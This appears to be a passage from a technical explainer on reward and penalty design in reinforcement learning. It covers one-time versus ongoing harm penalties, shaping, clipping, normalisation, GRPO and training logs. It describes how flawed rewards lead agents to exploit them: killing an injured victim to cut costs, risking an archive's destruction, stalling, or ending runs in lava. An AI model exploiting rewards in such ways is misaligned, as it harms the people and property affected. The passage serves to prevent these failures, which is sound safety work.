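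Now suppose the victim survives, but at a quality of 0.3, and needs care costing $60,000 a year. Ignoring discounting, the lost quality of life is worth $1 million and the care costs $1.2 million, so the total is $2.2 million. This is $600,000 more than the damages for death, even though both figures are plausible estimates of the loss. An agent that pays these amounts as they arise could improve its return by killing the person it has injured.

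The remedy, as described earlier, is for the designer to keep charging the agent for the care after the death. Killing the injured person then adds $600,000, the value of the remaining life, to the agent's penalty without reducing the charge for care.

### Marginal deterrence

Even when no penalty ends another, the agent may have to choose between harms of different severity. The economist George Stigler wrote about this in 1970 as marginal deterrence. If a thief would lose a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Shavell developed the point in 1992. People who aren't deterred by punishment from doing harm still have a reason to choose the lesser harm if the expected punishment rises with severity.

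Suppose an agent can gain 120 by damaging the archive or 140 by destroying it. With penalties of 100 and 150, damage is worth 20 and destruction −10, so the agent damages the archive. If the training software caps every penalty at 100, destruction is worth 40 and the agent destroys it. The designer should check that the penalties still differ after any such cap. Lowering the penalty for damage would restore a gap, but it would make more shortcuts that cause damage worthwhile.

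The worse harm must also carry the larger penalty after accounting for the chance of detection. Arlen describes the standard correction for harms that sometimes go unpunished, which is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer will be held liable. Suppose a monitoring tool always detects a damaged archive but detects a missing one only half the time, because it skips volumes that no longer exist. A penalty of 150 for destruction then averages only 75, less than the 100 for damage. The designer would have to double the destruction penalty to 300 or, preferably, fix the tool.

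## Why equivalent penalties train agents differently

An ongoing penalty of 1 and the equivalent one-time penalty of 100 can produce different agents because the rewards arrive at different times. Training software also often rescales the rewards before the agent learns from them.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

In 2003 Wiewiora compared two agents that used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. One agent received shaping rewards from a potential Φ. The other received none, but its table started with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. Wiewiora proved that if both agents have the same experiences, they make the same updates. The two agents' estimates for every action in state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), so they choose actions with the same probabilities under most of the usual rules.

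The one-time penalty equals the ongoing penalty plus a shaping term with a potential of −100 after the harm. An agent whose value estimates start at zero therefore learns under the one-time penalty exactly as it would under the ongoing penalty if it started out valuing a destroyed archive at −100.

The one-time penalty gives the agent a large head start in learning. Suppose each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, and ignore the task reward. Under the one-time penalty, the estimate for deleting the archive passes −50 on the seventh deletion. Under an ongoing penalty with all estimates starting at zero, the agent first has to learn how bad a destroyed archive is. Its estimate for the destroyed archive falls by only 0.1 on the first step and takes about 690 steps to reach −50. The estimate for the deletion lags further behind, because the agent learns it from the estimate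 for the destroyed archive.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. Wiewiora's proof covers values stored in a table, and a neural network has no separate entry for each state that a designer could set in advance. Shaping is still easy to add to a network's rewards, so it can give the network a head start that would be hard to build in directly.

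### Adding a constant to the potential

If a designer adds the same number K to every potential, each reward in an endless run changes by −(1 − γ)K and the ranking of policies stays the same. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that K can still determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time. When all estimates start at the same value, the first update raises an action's estimate if its reward is above (1 − γ) times that value and lowers it if the reward is below.

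For example, a penalty of 1 for each step without the archive differs by a constant from a bonus of 1 for each step with it. If all estimates start at zero, the penalty lowers the estimate for deleting the archive and doesn't change the estimates for harmless actions. The bonus raises the estimate for the first harmless action the agent tries, so the agent tends to repeat that action and may be slow to discover better ones.

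Müller and Kudenko tested this in a grid where the potential pointed straight to the goal, using starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. With no reward except at the goal, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting estimate. They also tried Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets a penalty of 1 on every step. Agents were most reliable when the constant cancelled this penalty.

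The constant causes problems at the end of a run, where the potential has to be zero. In a version of the grid where the agent lost 1 per step, the matching constant produced a large positive reward whenever a run ended, even if it ended by timing out. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier run had timed out.

### More deaths in lava

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured the mistakes that agents make while learning from shaped rewards. They used PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps, on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent had 324 steps to reach the opposite corner of a 9×9 grid. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one gap blocked the way. In LavaCrossing, the barrier was lava, and stepping into it ended the run with no task reward. Reaching the goal earned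 a reward of up to 1, which was higher for faster crossings. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7×7 or 5×5 area.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents for 3 million steps each, ten for every combination of task, view and reward. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and another on the shortest path around obstacles. Both started at −1 and rose towards 0 at the goal. Lava ends the run, so the theory requires both potentials to be 0 there too, and they were.

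This gives the agent a reward for dying. Halfway to the goal the potential is −0.5, so a step into lava gives a shaping reward of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. With the straight-line potential, the best step towards the goal gives only about 0.12. Dying is still a bad policy, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the run ends in lava or at the goal, and only the goal adds task reward. But until the agent has found the goal, it has no experience of that task reward, and stepping into lava gives a larger immediate reward than moving towards the goal.

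The table shows the share of training runs that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| View | No shaping | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.533 |
| 5×5 | 0.187 | 0.430 | 0.582 |

The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths because it doesn't account for the lava and can lead the agent right up to it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering this potential on squares next to the lava, as a warning, but the death rate with the 7×7 view was 0.563, no better than before. A lower potential beside the lava also makes the step into the lava more rewarding.

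Khabibullaev and Dandekar hadn't registered a test of these death rates in advance, so the results are exploratory. Still, the increase from the straight-line potential with the 5×5 view was 0.39 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.48), which is unlikely to be chance.

The registered tests of shaping measured learning speed by the average success rate over all of training. In LavaCrossing with the 7×7 view, this was 0.84 with the shortest-path potential, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping was borderline with the 7×7 view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the 5×5 view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in LavaCrossing. With the 5×5 view, agents learned fastest with the shortest-path potential, but it also more than doubled their early deaths. A registered test found no evidence that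 shaping helps more when the view is smaller.

Another 20 agents received a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for moving away, and none learned either task. Even with proper shaping, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential in SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view went in loops until time ran out. Without discounting, their timed-out runs collected more reward than runs that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added a constant to the potential to reverse this, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned, so the cause remains unknown.

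The experiments used two small grids and one PPO configuration, with no separate penalty for lava, so they can't show whether a one-time or an ongoing penalty would have caused fewer deaths. But the reward for dying has a close parallel in the archive example. With a terminal potential of 0, the converted penalty gives back 99 on the last step if the archive is gone. This reinforces an untrained agent's last action, so if it ended the run by crashing the servers, it will at first learn to crash them.

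### Clipping and running normalisation

Large rewards can disrupt training, so software often shrinks them. DQN, an early algorithm for playing Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, but left the agent unable to tell large rewards from small ones. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), clipping can lead an agent to maximise how often it is rewarded instead of its total reward.

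Clipping turns a one-time penalty of 100 into 1 and leaves an ongoing penalty of 1 unchanged. In an endless run at γ = 0.99, the ongoing penalty's discounted total is then 100 times the one-time penalty. If the software clips the task reward and penalty together, the −99 on the harmful step becomes −1, only 2 below the usual reward. The shortcut in the archive example, which saves the agent about 1, is then worth taking at up to a 50% chance of destroying the archive, although the designer intended a limit of about 1%. Clipping also reduces a refund of 100 or a closing charge of 99 to 1.

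Leaving large rewards unscaled can be just as bad as clipping them. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained agents on a simple catching game. A standard algorithm scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards but 0.002 when the researchers multiplied the rewards by 1,000. Adding Pop-Art, a method introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), raised the second score to 0.996. Pop-Art rescales the targets from which the network learns and adjusts its output layer to keep its predictions the same in the original units. It is therefore a better choice than clipping for a one-time penalty in the hundreds or thousands.

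Other software divides each reward by a running measure of how much rewards have varied. Suppose it uses the standard deviation, which has settled at 0.1 after 10,000 ordinary steps. One reward of −99 raises it to about 1, so the scaled task rewards shrink to a tenth of their former size. If no more harm occurs, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 by the millionth step. Dividing every reward by the same constant wouldn't change the best policy, but this divisor changes during training, so the strength of the task signal changes too. An ongoing penalty of 1 disturbs the scaling less because it never produces an extreme reward.

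Bahrpeyma suggests that designers log the task reward and the shaping reward separately, and consider normalising them separately. But normalising a harm penalty separately makes a penalty of 50 look the same as a penalty of 100, so the designer then has to use a weight to reset the balance between the penalty and the task reward.

### Group normalisation

In GRPO, described earlier, an attempt's score relative to its group is called its advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the formula:

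advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose seven of eight attempts earn 0 and one earns −C. The mean is −C/8 and the standard deviation is √7·C/8, so the bad attempt scores −7/√7 = −2.65, whatever the value of C. Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of attempts, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which gives −2.47. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no attempt in a group of G can score beyond ±√(G − 1), which is ±2.65 for eight attempts. With two attempts, the better one scores +1 and the worse one −1, so only the sign of the difference matters, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

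A larger penalty does hide differences between the other attempts. In the next table, four attempts succeed and earn 1, three fail harmlessly and earn 0, and one destroys the archive and earns −C.

| Penalty C | Destroyed the archive | Failed harmlessly | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.98 | −0.54 | +0.90 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.21 | +0.50 |
| 100 | −2.65 | +0.36 | +0.39 |

With a penalty of 100, training reinforces the harmless failures almost as strongly as the successes.

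Group normalisation can also reverse the designer's decision about a risk. Suppose a shortcut adds 5 to the final reward but has a 1% chance of destroying the archive, which carries a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty of 10 exceeds the gain, so the agent should avoid the shortcut. Now suppose four of eight attempts take it. In 96% of such groups nothing goes wrong, so each shortcut gets a normalised score of +1 and each careful attempt gets −1. In nearly all the other groups, one shortcut destroys the archive and scores −2.65, while the remaining seven attempts score about +0.38. On average a shortcut scores about +0.95, so training encourages it. Raising the penalty to a million makes no difference. In this example, training encourages the shortcut as long as its risk is below about 25%.

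*SocialRL* (2026) proves that, for a version of GRPO that scores each turn of a conversation, the error in the direction of training shrinks in proportion to the group size. But when the risk of harm is 1%, a group needs hundreds of attempts before it is likely to include a harmful one.

Comparing attempts also fails to teach the agent to avoid a harm when every attempt causes it. If all eight attempts destroy the archive and otherwise do equally well, a one-time penalty gives them the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the comparison. Under an ongoing penalty, their rewards depend on when they destroyed the archive, so training encourages the agent to delay destroying it.

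Small per-step rewards have the opposite problem, because group normalisation can make them far too strong. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on tasks that included simulated housework. The agent received a reward of 10 for success, plus 0.1 times the change at each step in how accurately it predicted its next observation. These changes largely cancel over a run, so their total could never add more than 0.1. But when every attempt in a group failed, they accounted for most of the remaining differences in reward between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled those differences up to the size of a normal training signal.

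All eleven agents trained with this bonus and the standard normalisation collapsed. Those in the housework simulation ended up predicting perfectly but never succeeding at the task. Reducing the bonus's factor from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't help, because the division in the normalisation cancels it. When Wang left out the division, the agent succeeded 51.6% of the time, about the same as the 49.5% for an agent with no bonus. An ongoing penalty could go wrong in the same way. A designer might choose a penalty of 0.01 per step to be cautious, but it would dominate training whenever the attempts otherwise earned the same reward.

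Researchers have proposed several changes to the division:

- **Leave it out.** Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe this as the main difference between GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO. In the shortcut example, the average score for a shortcut becomes −2.5, so training discourages it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division helped when rewards were noisy and made little difference when they were simply right or wrong.
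- **Normalise each reward separately.** Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, normalise the task reward and each penalty before combining them with weights. A weight of 10 on the archive penalty would give the bad attempt −26.5, and the successes would still stand out from the failures. In a grid world with lava, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, this kept violations within set limits better than combining the rewards first did.
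- **Divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.** *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tests this for recommendation systems. A harmful attempt then keeps its size relative to other groups, although it also shrinks their scores.
- **Limit the influence of extreme rewards.** Li and colleagues do this to protect training from faulty rewards. It preserves the differences between ordinary attempts, but treats a deliberate penalty of 100 as if it were an error.

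Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation has its own risks. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The model produced the right format 76% of the time with standard GRPO, 0% without the division, and 81% when each reward was normalised separately.

### Which action gets the blame

A one-time penalty falls on the step that caused the harm, but it may be very rare in the training data. Suppose an agent destroys the archive once in 1,000 runs of 100 steps, on average halfway through. Many algorithms learn from random batches of stored steps. If each batch holds 256 steps, the one-time penalty appears in about one batch in 390, while an ongoing penalty appears in about one in eight.

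Most of those extra examples come from after the harm, when nothing the agent does can change the penalty. They help it learn that a destroyed archive is bad, but not how the archive was destroyed. It can learn that only from the harmful step, which is equally rare under both schemes. If the agent destroys the archive early in most runs, an ongoing penalty also leaves it with little experience of looking after an intact one.

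PPO judges an action partly by the rewards that follow it, and with Khabibullaev and Dandekar's settings, the weight on those rewards falls by about 6% per step. Before the agent has learned to predict future penalties, an ongoing penalty of 1 per step therefore counts for only about 17 against the harmful action, while the one-time penalty immediately counts for the full 100. The two become equal once the agent's predictions are accurate.

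GRPO makes no such predictions. In its usual form, every word the model writes during an attempt gets the same advantage, so even a one-time penalty doesn't single out the command that deleted the archive. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a reward for each step. This version normalises all the step rewards in the group together, then sets each step's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onwards. The table shows the results for eight runs of 100 steps, where one run destroys the archive on step 20. All rewards other than the penalty are zero.

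| Step in the harmful run | Advantage with one-time penalty of 100 | Advantage with ongoing penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24.8 | −235 |
| 20 (the harm) | −25.4 | −241 |
| 60 | +1.5 | −122 |

Neither scheme separates the harmful step from the ones before it, though other runs can correct this if they take the same early steps safely. The schemes differ much more in how they treat the steps after the harm. On step 60 the agent may be doing excellent work on the servers, but the ongoing penalty strongly discourages it from repeating that work. The one-time penalty therefore assigns blame much more accurately in this kind of training.

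These comparisons are calculations. Wang tested a bonus for predictions, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potentials for reaching a goal, so neither experiment shows which harm penalty trains agents better. A designer could find out by training agents under each scheme with several random seeds, adding the closing charge to the ongoing penalty. The designer would then compare how often the agents destroy the archive, both during training and at the end.

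### Signs to watch for in training logs

The most useful number to log is the count of harms, taken directly from the harm flag. Total reward can rise while harms become more common, and a final evaluation misses harms from early in training. Without shaping, 61% of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's LavaCrossing runs ended in lava during the first 50,000 steps, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. If training can cause real damage, those early harms matter as much as later ones.

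The designer should also log the task reward and the penalty separately, before and after any clipping or normalisation. Several patterns in these logs each indicate a specific problem.

| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Runs become shorter once harm has occurred | The agent is escaping an ongoing penalty or collecting a shaping reward for ending the run |
| Timed-out runs earn more than completed ones | The reward favours stalling |
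| Task rewards shrink suddenly after one harm | A large penalty has raised the running standard deviation |
| Harmful attempts score about −2.65 in groups of eight, whatever the penalty | Group normalisation has cancelled the size of the penalty |
| Successes and harmless failures score almost the same | The penalty is hiding the task reward |
| The estimated value of a destroyed archive, counting only penalties, stays far above −100 under an ongoing penalty | The agent hasn't learned the full cost, or the software treats time limits as real endings |

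With GRPO, it also helps to track how many groups contain both harmful and harmless attempts, because only those groups teach the model to avoid the harm. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing harm, about 92% of groups of eight contain no harmful attempt. Bay and Yearick recommend a similar check on how often all attempts in a group get the same reward.

Wang developed an alarm for the collapse caused by the prediction bonus. It goes off when the agent's choices have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95% accurate and its runs last at least 95% of the time allowed. In a held-out test, the alarm detected all three collapses between 13 and 73 training updates in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. A designer using a harm penalty would need different thresholds, but could look for the same combination of less varied behaviour, a nearly perfect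 score on the added reward and runs that last nearly to the time limit. Early warning matters because Wang couldn't restore an agent after it had collapsed, even by removing the division that caused the collapse.
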